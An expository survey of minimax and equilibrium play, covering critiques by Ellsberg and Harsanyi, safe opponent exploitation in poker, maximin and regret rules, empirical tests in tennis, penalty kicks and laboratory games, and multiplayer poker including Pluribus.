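Daniel Ellsberg attacked this assumption in his 1956 article "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist". He thought minimax play suited only a player "who is forced, reluctantly, to make decisions" and wants only to keep losses small. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, explains that Ellsberg's duelist doubts whether the adversary will play minimax. Ellsberg thought it almost universal for players to be uncertain about what others believe about them.

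Suppose the row player in the running game expects the column player to choose Left 60% of the time instead of the minimax 40%. The row player would then average 0.6 by playing Top, but still only 0.4 by playing the minimax strategy. Risk aversion can't justify playing the minimax strategy here, because the payoffs are utilities and already include the player's attitude to risk.

A defender of minimax play can question the basis for the 60% figure. If the row player's reasoning leads to Top, the column player may follow the same reasoning and choose Right, which leaves the row player with 0. The prediction is therefore risky, but a player with good evidence about the opponent, such as records of many earlier games, may still do better by using that evidence.

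### Best responding to one's beliefs

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat the opponent's choice like any other uncertain event, assigning probabilities to what the opponent might do and choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. On this view, an equilibrium matters only as evidence of how the opponent will play.

John Harsanyi replied that this ignores important information, namely that the opponent is also a rational person trying to predict the player, and that each knows this about the other. He thought game theorists should work out which beliefs are reasonable in that situation, instead of accepting whatever beliefs the players happen to have.

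However, players who know that they are both rational won't necessarily play minimax. Best responses in the running game form a cycle, so a rational player can choose Top because she expects her rational opponent to choose Left, which she thinks he will do because he expects Bottom, and so on. Harsanyi's conclusion also requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Zappia quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim, who wrote in 1984 that Nash behaviour is not "a necessary consequence of rationality".

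Harsanyi's answer is better for two players who share a correct theory of the game, while Kadane and Larkey's is better for a player facing a particular opponent, if that player's beliefs are good.

In a simple repeated game, a player can easily form good beliefs about an opponent who never changes strategy. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the player starts with an equal count for each of the opponent's actions, adds one to an action's count whenever the opponent uses it, and best-responds to the resulting frequencies. Only the average of the player's beliefs matters, because the expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. But this method is almost the same as fictitious play, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move.

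Poker is harder because players who fold don't show their cards. One common method draws a sample of possible strategies before play and then updates the probability of each. Ganzfried shows that this can fail even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the sample contains these strategies:

| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three probabilities |
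|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The average of the three strategies is exactly right. But every time the opponent uses each action once, the likelihoods of the strategies are multiplied by the products in the last column. The player therefore becomes certain of the first strategy and always answers with scissors, expecting to win 0.2 per round but earning 0. An opponent who noticed could win every round with rock.

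Ganzfried's alternative is to search all strategies, represented in sequence form, for the one that best fits the observations and the player's prior beliefs. The problem is concave, so a program can solve it efficiently. The estimate approaches the opponent's actual strategy if that strategy is fixed, the observations are enough to identify it, and play keeps reaching the relevant decisions.

### When the player chooses the strategy

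Most people find minimax play convincing when each player makes a single choice from a matrix. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, used examples to question whether the same reasoning works in games with several moves, where players learn things before they act.

In Kuhn poker, a player who guards against the worst case may play differently depending on whether they choose their strategy before the deal or after seeing a bet. Suppose the responder has the queen and the opener bets. The responder's minimax strategy, chosen before the deal, is to call a third of the time. But a responder who considers the worst case only after seeing the bet will always fold, because the worst possibility is then that the opener bets only with the king, in which case calling loses 2 and folding loses 1.

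A responder who follows this rule but otherwise plays the minimax strategy can lose an average of 1/9 per hand instead of winning 1/18. Before the deal, the worst opponent for someone who always folds the queen is one who bluffs with every jack, but after the bet it is one who never bluffs. Worst-case reasoning therefore leads to inconsistent choices unless the player commits to a plan in advance.

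Equilibrium beliefs avoid the inconsistency. If the opener uses a minimax strategy that includes some bluffs, calling and folding with the queen are equally good, so the responder has no reason either to follow the plan or to abandon it.

### Why keep to the exact probabilities

The same puzzle arises whenever an equilibrium involves randomising. If the column player in the running game uses the minimax strategy, the row player earns 2/5 from Top, Bottom or any mixture of them. A row player who is certain of this has no reason to choose Top exactly 80% of the time. As Sorin points out, the argument for equilibrium play would work only if each player's equilibrium strategy were the only best reply.

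The usual answer is that the probabilities protect the row player in case the column player does something else. Any probability of Top other than 80% leaves the row player with less than 2/5 against one of the column player's two moves, Left or Right. The reason to use the exact mix is therefore that it guarantees 2/5, and a player who is certain what the opponent will do no longer has that reason.

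Harsanyi offered another explanation in 1973, in which nobody randomises deliberately. Suppose the row player gets a small private bonus for choosing Top, equally likely to be any number between −0.1 and 0.1. The column player gets a similar bonus for choosing Left, and neither player knows the other's. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top when the bonus is above about −0.061, which happens 80.4% of the time. The column player chooses Left when the bonus is above about 0.018, or 41.2% of the time.

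Each player almost always has a single best choice, but the choices look random to the opponent. As the bonuses shrink, the frequencies approach the minimax probabilities of 80% and 40%. This explains how players could reach those frequencies without tossing a coin. Playing this way protects a player only as long as the opponent can't guess their bonuses.

### An opponent and indifferent nature

The statistician Abraham Wald extended worst-case reasoning to decisions where the uncertainty doesn't come from an opponent. His maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst payoff is highest. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret instead, which is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is the difference between its payoff and the highest payoff any action would have given in the same circumstances.

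Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet:

| | Dry year | Wet year | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy crop | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Thirsty crop | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Under maximin, the farmer plants the hardy crop to avoid getting only 2. Under minimax regret, the farmer plants the thirsty crop, because its payoff is at most 1 below that of the better choice, while the hardy crop's could be 7 below. A farmer who maximises expected payoff plants the thirsty crop if the chance of a wet year is more than 1/8.

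Maximin would be sensible if a rival upstream controlled the water and gained whatever the farmer lost. The rival would never lose by cutting off the water and would gain if the farmer had planted the thirsty crop, so the farmer should expect a dry field. The weather, however, does not depend on what would hurt the farmer. The hardy crop returns 7 less than the thirsty crop in a wet year and only 1 more in a dry one, yet a farmer following maximin would plant it even if the thirsty crop returned 1,000 in a wet year. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst outcome is catastrophic and the decision maker has no idea how likely it is.

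Minimax regret accounts for the lost opportunity, but its answer can depend on options that would not be chosen. Suppose the farmer could also plant a desert crop that pays 10 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. The thirsty crop's largest regret rises from 1 to 8, while the hardy crop's stays at 7 and the desert crop's is 10. The farmer would now switch from the thirsty crop to the hardy one, even though the desert crop is not selected.

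It isn't always clear whether there is an opponent. In a problem that Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. This preference contradicts Savage's theory, in which people act as if they assign a definite probability to every event.

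Dominiak and Duersch (2015) suggest in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* that people may see the task as a game against whoever filled the urn. The equilibrium then depends on whether that person gains when the bettor loses or when the bettor wins. But suspicion alone doesn't justify avoiding the unknown urn if the bettor can choose the colour. The bettor's minimax strategy is to choose it by tossing a fair coin, which, as Howard Raiffa pointed out, gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

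### What safety costs

Rock-paper-scissors gives simple numbers for the cost of safety. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what several strategies earn against this opponent, and in the worst case against any opponent:

| Rock, paper, scissors | Average against this opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
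| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.025 | −0.1 |
| 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The second strategy is to play the equilibrium strategy with probability 0.9 and paper with probability 0.1. The third has the same worst case but earns twice as much, because it takes the extra probability of paper entirely from scissors, which does badly against an opponent who favours rock.

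McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, called a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below a safe value. The third strategy is the best 0.1-safe response to this opponent. Finding such strategies directly was too slow for even moderately sized games.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a faster method, called a restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the player's model with probability p and can do anything otherwise. In the example, if p is below 2/3, the restricted response is the equilibrium strategy, because the opponent's free play can make up for the excess of rock. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. Above 8/9, it is to always play paper. So a player who assumes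 the worst possible opponent if the model is wrong should be at least about 89% confident in the model before playing only paper.

They proved that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted response without being more exploitable. Such a strategy would do better against the fixed part of the opponent's play and at least as well against the free part. It would then score higher than the restricted response in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted response is optimal there.

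The researchers tested the method in two-player limit hold'em. They compared restricted responses with approximate best responses, both built from models of particular poker programs, and with a single near-equilibrium strategy. These are some of the winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Best response's average against all eight programs | Restricted response's average against all eight |
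|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

The best responses won the most against the programs they were built for, but three of the four lost heavily on average against the full set. The restricted responses still won much more than the near-equilibrium strategy against the programs they were built for, and their averages against the full set were close to that strategy's 56. They are therefore worth using mainly when the player has some idea who the opponent is.

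Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against two programs it had no models of. A similar player using best responses did poorly against both.

Another reason not to judge strategies only by their worst case is that exploitability ignores how likely that case is and often correlates poorly with results against actual opponents (Davis, 2015).

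### Exploiting an opponent within a limit

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that a player can't exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), they disproved this in 2015. Before the player can safely exploit the opponent, the opponent must give something away by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this a gift. The player can keep a running total of gifts and risk no more than that total.

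Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every action does equally well against the equilibrium strategy. A player therefore cannot gain the 0.25 available in the example without some risk.

The card-guessing game does have gifts. Against the picker's minimax strategy, a guesser who tries the cards in the order 1, 2, 3 pays 1/5 more than the value on average, a gift of 1/5. The picker's best response to this guesser is to pick card 3 every time, which earns 3. But a guesser who expected this would start with 3 and pay only 1, so the response has an exploitability of 4/5. After collecting four gifts, the picker can play this response once without the total expected payoff falling below the total value of the rounds played.

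The picker can count a gift only when the guesser's moves prove there was one. If the card is 1, the guesser finds it at once, so the picker cannot count a gift, because the guesser might have intended to try 3 next, which would not have been a mistake. In large games, where nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy, Jeary and Turrini replace the value with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy.

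*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't require gifts, because it allows a small total loss. The method works if the minimax strategy uses every action. The player needs to see only their own payoffs. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the player's total expected payoff is at most 1 below what the minimax strategy would have earned, however long play lasts. Against a fixed opponent who plays badly enough to be exploited, the player's winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

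The player mixes the minimax strategy with a learning rule, giving the rule only a tiny weight at first. If another strategy seems to be doing much better than minimax play, the player doubles the rule's weight and starts a new phase. The player risks at most 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, and leaves each phase with an estimated profit at least as large as the amount risked in it. The profits from earlier phases therefore cover all but 1 of the current risk.

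The paper's formulas guarantee the player a profit against the opponent who favours rock only after about a million rounds, although the player might profit sooner.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) proposed checking each strategy's exploitability before using it. The program compares the opponent's action frequencies with those at equilibrium and acts only on statistically clear differences. It assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence and computes a restricted response. It then calculates an exact best response to that strategy and rejects the strategy if its exploitability is over a set limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't take its exploitability over the limit.

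In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, the program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence before exploiting its opponent. A third program used the same model but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, compared with a budget of 0.15, for the same reason that mixing in pure paper was inefficient in rock-paper-scissors.

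The budget applies to each hand, so losses can add up. Over 800 hands, an opponent who always knew the program's strategy could win an average of up to 120 chips more than the value. The method also requires a game small enough to compute exact best responses. In a larger version of Leduc, the program often had too little evidence to act on in short matches.

Learning about an opponent can itself reduce a player's payoff. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to strategies used only to gather information, such as calling more often to see the opponent's cards. An opponent may also play badly on purpose to mislead the player and then punish the response. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), most earlier methods protect against such deception or tolerate errors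 in the model, but not both.

### Equilibrium play after a mistake

An equilibrium strategy can also miss easy gains after an opponent's mistake. Suppose the opponent can either end a game in a draw, worth 0 to both players, or blunder. After the blunder, the player can win either 5 or 1. A strategy that takes the 1 is still a minimax strategy, because it guarantees 0 and gives the opponent no reason to blunder. A program that looks only for an equilibrium may therefore return a strategy that plays badly in positions a good opponent would avoid.

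Refinements of Nash equilibrium rule out such strategies. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium (1965) requires best responses in every subgame, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. Under this condition, the player would have to take the 5. But in games with hidden information, a position after a mistake often doesn't begin a separate subgame, so the condition may not apply there.

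Selten proposed a stronger refinement in 1975. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must remain best responses when opponents make every possible mistake with some tiny probability. A program can approximate one in a zero-sum game by requiring each move to have at least a small probability. These requirements are linear in the sequence form, so linear programming still works. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, instead specifies what players believe at each information set and requires them to act optimally given those beliefs.

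The right reply can depend on which mistakes are more likely. Suppose the opponent can again end the game in a draw or make one of two errors, and the player can tell that there was an error but not which one. The player's payoffs are:

| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 2 | 3 |
| Reply Y | 1 | 6 |

If the errors are equally likely, Y is better, with an average of 3.5 against 2.5 for X. Trembling-hand perfection allows either reply because it doesn't fix how likely each error is. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, players make worse mistakes much less often. B is worse for the opponent than A whichever reply the player uses, so an error is almost certainly A and the player should choose X.

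Refinements select strategies that do well against rare mistakes, which may not be the best strategies against an opponent who makes them often. In the earlier three-by-three matrix with several equilibria, trembling-hand perfection selects row 2 over row 1 because row 2 does better if the column player mistakenly chooses column 3. Row 3 earns even more against column 3, but only 0 against column 1. If the column player uses only columns 1 and 3, row 3 is better than row 2 only when the column player chooses column 3 more than a third of the time.

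## Whether people play minimax strategies

People might play minimax out of skill or habit, whether or not a rational player should. Researchers have tested this with students playing cards for small change and with professional athletes. Most of the students don't play minimax. The athletes come much closer, although recent studies with more detailed data have found systematic departures even among the best tennis players.

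### What the theory predicts

Suppose two people repeatedly play a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and both use their minimax strategies. Every action a player uses should earn the same average payoff. Players should use each action as often as the equilibrium requires, and each choice should be independent of earlier rounds.

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can check all of this. In sport, nobody knows the payoff matrix, so researchers mostly test for equal payoffs and independence. The equal-payoff test checks the opponent's strategy. In the running example, Top and Bottom earn the same only if the column player chooses Left 40% of the time. Similarly, if a tennis player wins equally often when serving to either side, that is evidence that the receiver is guessing in the right proportions.

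### O'Neill's card game

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published the best-known laboratory test. Two players each choose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker. The first player wins if both choose the Joker or if they choose different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20%, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds. A round can only be won or lost, so attitudes to risk don't matter. O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each and paid the winner of each round five cents.

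As a group, O'Neill's players were close to the prediction. They chose the Joker 39% of the time, according to figures in Walker and Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*. But Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support for the theory than O'Neill had. Choices depended on earlier choices, and several players responded to their opponents' past moves. Players also got no closer to minimax with experience.

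Individual players were often far from 40%, with Joker use ranging from 16% to 72%, but their errors cancelled in the average. Fourteen of the 50 players were outside the range from 30% to 50%, when chance alone would put about two outside it. In one pair, the second player chose the Joker 72% of the time. The first player could have won 72% of the rounds by always playing the Joker, but chose it only a third of the time and won 42%. Walker and Wooders found unequal win rates, at the 5% significance level, for 10 of the 50 players, when chance would produce about two or three. At the same level, 15 players failed a test of independence, 13 of them because they switched between the Joker and the number cards too often.

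Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, tested whether people know the right probabilities but can't randomise, by getting players of O'Neill's game to reveal the mixed strategies they intended to use. Those weren't minimax strategies either. However, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, reported laboratory support for the theory in two-person zero-sum games.

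### Tennis serves and the problem of small samples

Students in a laboratory have only an hour to learn an unfamiliar game, and they play for a few dollars, so in 2001 Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis instead. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to guess which. Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten important matches and treated each match as four separate games, one for each combination of server and side of the court.

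Servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. Of the 40 games, only one had left and right win rates that differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two. However, the players switched between left and right too often for their serves to be random.

Equal win rates are a weak result if the test would have missed unequal ones. Each of the 40 games had only about 76 serves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in win rates near 65%, one would need about 1,400 serves in each direction. Combining the games helps, but not enough to detect small errors. Walker and Wooders illustrate this with a game in which the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time:

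| Receiver guesses left | Server wins when serving left | Server wins when serving right | Chance that the combined test detects the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 61.0% | 58% |
| 40% | 70.6% | 58.6% | 98% |

The 8.5% is barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when the receiver makes no error at all.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, largely removed this objection with ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. For men, they found no sign of unequal win rates. For women, win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was in the higher-ranked half of the sample, but clearly not when she was in the lower half. The researchers suspect that a man who guesses badly loses so many points to the faster serves in men's tennis that he never reaches the top tournaments.

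They also confirmed in their larger sample that servers switch too often. After serving right, a man who serves left and right equally often overall would serve right again only 42% of the time, and a woman only 34%. Higher-ranked men were less predictable, while rank made no difference among women.

In a simulation with 7,000 games of 30 serves each, their test had an 85% chance of detecting that receivers guessed left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. But every receiver in that simulation made the same error. If some guessed left too often and others too rarely, the test could easily miss differences of several percentage points, because each game has few serves.

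### Individual rivalries and important points

Studying particular players requires many serves between the same two people. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses such data, including 3,208 first serves by Roger Federer to Rafael Nadal. It adds serves aimed at the receiver's body, which earlier studies had left out. It also estimates how each choice affects the chance of winning the whole service game, a run of points with the same server, which makes small errors easier to see. If points are independent, raising the server's chance of winning each one from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the service game from 50% to 62%.

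In a tennis study of 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, the server could have done better with a different strategy in every case. Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, by the study's estimate.

The estimated gain is probably too large. The calculation picks whichever serve looks best in each situation, and some will look best only by chance. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategies on randomly altered estimates, but they centred these on the original estimates, so the original chance errors carried over. They also assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, though they acknowledge that a real opponent eventually would. The finding that win rates are unequal is more convincing than the size of the gain.

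*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examined ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015. It separated important points, meaning those in tie-breaks or those on which the server was close to losing the service game, from the rest. Eight of the ten tended to save their better serves for the important points. The ten players' combined results contradicted the theory at the 1% level, but the same data gave few significant results when the points were not separated.

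This is good evidence against the model in which tennis players treat every point alike, but weaker evidence that they play badly. A receiver may get used to a serve, so it may make sense to save the best one for the most important points. The study also combined matches against different opponents. Stronger receivers force more important points, so some of the change may be due to differences between opponents.

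### A penalty kick worked out

A penalty kick is closer to a textbook game than a serve is, because the ball takes about 0.3 seconds to arrive and the result is known at once. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, collected 1,417 kicks from professional matches. These are the scoring rates, in percent, for right-footed kickers, with left and right as the goalkeeper sees them. Leaving out the few cases in which either player chose the centre gives a two-by-two game:

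| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 50.0 | 93.8 |
| Kick to the right | 97.6 | 73.2 |

Let g be the probability that the goalkeeper dives left. A kick to the left scores 93.8 − 43.8g percent of the time, and a kick to the right scores 73.2 + 24.4g percent. The two rates are equal when g is 0.30. The same calculation for the kicker gives a 0.36 probability of kicking left, and the value of the game is a scoring rate of 80.6%.

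| | Minimax | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks to the left | 36% | 42% |
| Dives to the left | 30% | 40% |
| Scoring rate of kicks to the left | 81% | 76% |
| Scoring rate of kicks to the right | 81% | 83% |

Kickers and goalkeepers both favour the goalkeeper's right, but less often than minimax play requires. These mistakes have only a small effect on the scoring rate, even against an opponent who exploits them. A kicker who knew the goalkeepers' frequencies could raise the scoring rate 2.4 points above the value by always kicking to the right, and a goalkeeper who knew the kickers' frequencies could lower it by 3.0 points by always diving left.

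With about 920 kicks, a seven-point difference in scoring rates is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't prove that any individual player made a mistake. Suppose one kicker scores 90% of the time on either side and kicks to the right 80% of the time, while another scores 70% on either side and kicks to the right 40% of the time. If they take equally many kicks, their combined scoring rate is 83% on the right and 75% on the left, even though each kicker does equally well on both sides.

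Palacios-Huerta therefore tested players one at a time. Scoring rates differed significantly between sides for only two of the 22 kickers with at least 30 kicks, and players' choices showed no pattern from one kick to the next. These samples are too small to show much about any one kicker. If a kicker scores 90% of the time on one side and 70% on the other, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time after 15 kicks to each side. However, Palacios-Huerta reports that the tests as a whole have substantial power. Gauriot and colleagues point out that the tests also treat all of a kicker's opponents as equally good.

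In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose published a study of 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues. Most of the kickers had taken only a few penalties, so the researchers looked for predictions that hold even when players differ in ability. One is that kickers should choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. This was true in their data and in Palacios-Huerta's, where 7.5% of kicks went to the centre and goalkeepers stayed there only 1.7% of the time.

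A later paper by Palacios-Huerta studies one player, Diego Maradona. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021), his scoring rates were statistically the same across strategies, and his choices were independent of one another.

### Baseball, American football and the return to the laboratory

Other professionals have followed minimax less closely. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied baseball pitches and American football plays and concluded that pitchers throw too many fastballs and football teams pass too rarely. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard that also found significantly different payoffs for different types of pitch. So years of practice and high stakes don't guarantee equilibrium play. However, payoffs are harder to measure in these sports than in a penalty kick,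 because a pitch or a play usually changes the situation without ending it.

If footballers mix well on the field, they might also do so in an unfamiliar game. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Two years later, Levitt, John List and David Reiley failed to reproduce this with American professional soccer players, poker players and bridge players, whose choices were generally no closer to minimax than those of subjects in earlier experiments.

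John Wooders also re-examined the original data in 2010 and argued that the footballers' play was inconsistent with equilibrium. Those who had used an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Compensating like this brings the overall frequencies closer to equilibrium than true randomising would, but it also makes their choices easier to predict. The evidence that skill at mixing carries over to new games is therefore weak.

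### Quantal response and level-k reasoning

Two other theories are meant to describe what people do instead. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. In the usual version, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's actual, error-prone play. If λ is 0, players choose every action with equal probability. As λ grows, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

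In O'Neill's game, minimax gives both players the same probability of choosing the Joker, but the first players chose it less often than the second players. Quantal response can account for this. If a win is worth 1 and λ is 12, the predictions come very close to the observed averages:

| | Minimax | Quantal response, λ = 12 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First players choose the Joker | 40% | 36.0% | 36.2% |
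| Second players choose the Joker | 40% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

This value of λ was chosen to fit the data, but a single number accounts for both averages. The model doesn't explain why individuals differed so much, since it gives everyone in the same role the same probabilities.

A sharper test changes only one player's payoffs, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. Suppose the row player in matching pennies earns 9 instead of 1 for matching on heads. In Nash equilibrium, the row player should still show heads half the time, because that keeps the column player indifferent between heads and tails. Quantal response predicts more heads, because matching on heads now earns more. Jack Ochs ran experiments of this kind in 1995, and players chose the action with the higher potential payoff more than half the time.

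Level-k theory drops the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other. A level-0 player chooses naively, often at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the running game, if level 0 means choosing at random, the levels play as follows:

| Level | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Left |
| 2 | Top | Right |
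| 3 | Bottom | Right |
| 4 | Bottom | Left |

Under level-k theory, a group of people who reason at different levels would appear to mix, although each member would be completely predictable. The group's frequencies would depend on how many people reason at each level, and would match the minimax probabilities only by coincidence. In O'Neill's game, first players choose number cards at level 1 and the Joker at level 2, while second players choose the Joker at both levels. The theory correctly predicts that second players choose the Joker more often than first players, but it greatly exaggerates the difference. It is more plausible for a first encounter than for 105 rounds against the same opponent or a decade-long tennis rivalry.

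Neither theory, in its basic form, explains why people switch too often. Walker and Wooders point to psychological experiments in which people who try to produce random sequences alternate too much. Anderson and colleagues suggest another possibility for tennis. If repeating a serve changes how well the server hits it or how well the receiver returns it, the payoffs depend on the previous serve, and serves would follow a pattern even if both players followed their equilibrium strategies exactly.

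## More than two players, and conflicts that are not pure

A tennis player or a penalty taker faces a single opponent, whose gains are the player's losses. But most poker games have more than two players, and most enemies share at least an interest in avoiding ruin. In both situations, players have much less reason to use a minimax strategy.

### A third player who absorbs the difference

In the road game, two drivers get 1 each if they keep to the same side and −10 each if they crash. A third player who makes no choices and gets the negative of the drivers' total would receive −2 when they pass safely and 20 when they crash. The payoffs would then add up to zero in every outcome, but the drivers' choices and payoffs would be unchanged. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that adding such a player turns any two-player general-sum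 game into a three-player zero-sum game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) treats adding players as essentially the same as dropping the zero-sum condition.

Three-player zero-sum games therefore have all the problems of general-sum games. They may have no single value, and their equilibrium strategies may not be interchangeable. Cai and Daskalakis note in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

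The same problems arise when all three players make choices. Suppose each shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three agree, nobody pays. This game has exactly three equilibria: everyone shows heads, everyone shows tails, or everyone tosses a fair coin. In each equilibrium, every player's average payoff is 0. But if the first player follows the tails equilibrium while the others follow the heads equilibrium, the first player loses 2, which is worse than in any equilibrium, even though all three are using equilibrium strategies.

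Playing safe doesn't solve the problem, because the most a player can guarantee alone is an average payoff of −1, while the payoff in every equilibrium is 0. Tossing a coin achieves that guarantee, and the player averages exactly −1 if the other two always agree.

A third player also makes coalitions possible. Two players who secretly toss one coin and both show the result win an average of 1 between them, whatever the third player does. If they have to randomise separately, a third player who knows their probabilities can always earn an average of at least 0. *Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) studies this difference in all symmetric zero-sum games with three players and two actions each. The payoffs don't determine which two players will join forces, since all three are in the same position, or how the partners will split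 the winnings. The excluded player can try to break up the pair by offering one of them a larger share.

### Pluribus

Six-player no-limit hold'em has no minimax guarantee either, but in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at it. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to explain why they didn't aim for an equilibrium. Each player in this game picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player picks an equilibrium separately, their combined choices will probably not form one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that would consistently beat strong humans in practice.

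Pluribus first computed a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself, using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples the game tree. With more than two players, this method still keeps regret low, but it may not converge to an equilibrium. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

During a hand, Pluribus improved on the blueprint by searching a limited distance ahead. At the end of the search, it let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. The search favoured balanced play because opponents could exploit a predictable strategy by switching to the continuation that worked best against it.

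Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two kinds of match. In one, it played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In the other, a single professional played against five copies of the program, which couldn't deliberately collude. The winnings are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction for luck:

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average winnings | Standard error |
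|---|---|---|---|
| One copy against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

Facebook AI calculated that the first result was worth about $5 per hand, or $1,000 per hour, at a dollar per chip. That would be a large margin between professionals, but the estimate is imprecise. The range within two standard errors of 48 is −2 to 98. The result was significant in the researchers' one-sided test, and so was the combined result of the other two matches. Together, these results are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but they don't establish how much stronger it was.

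The matches Pluribus played don't show that its strategy is safe. Poker's rules forbid collusion, so nobody tested it against a coalition. Its methods may also work better in hold'em than in other multiplayer games, because players often fold early and leave only two in the hand.

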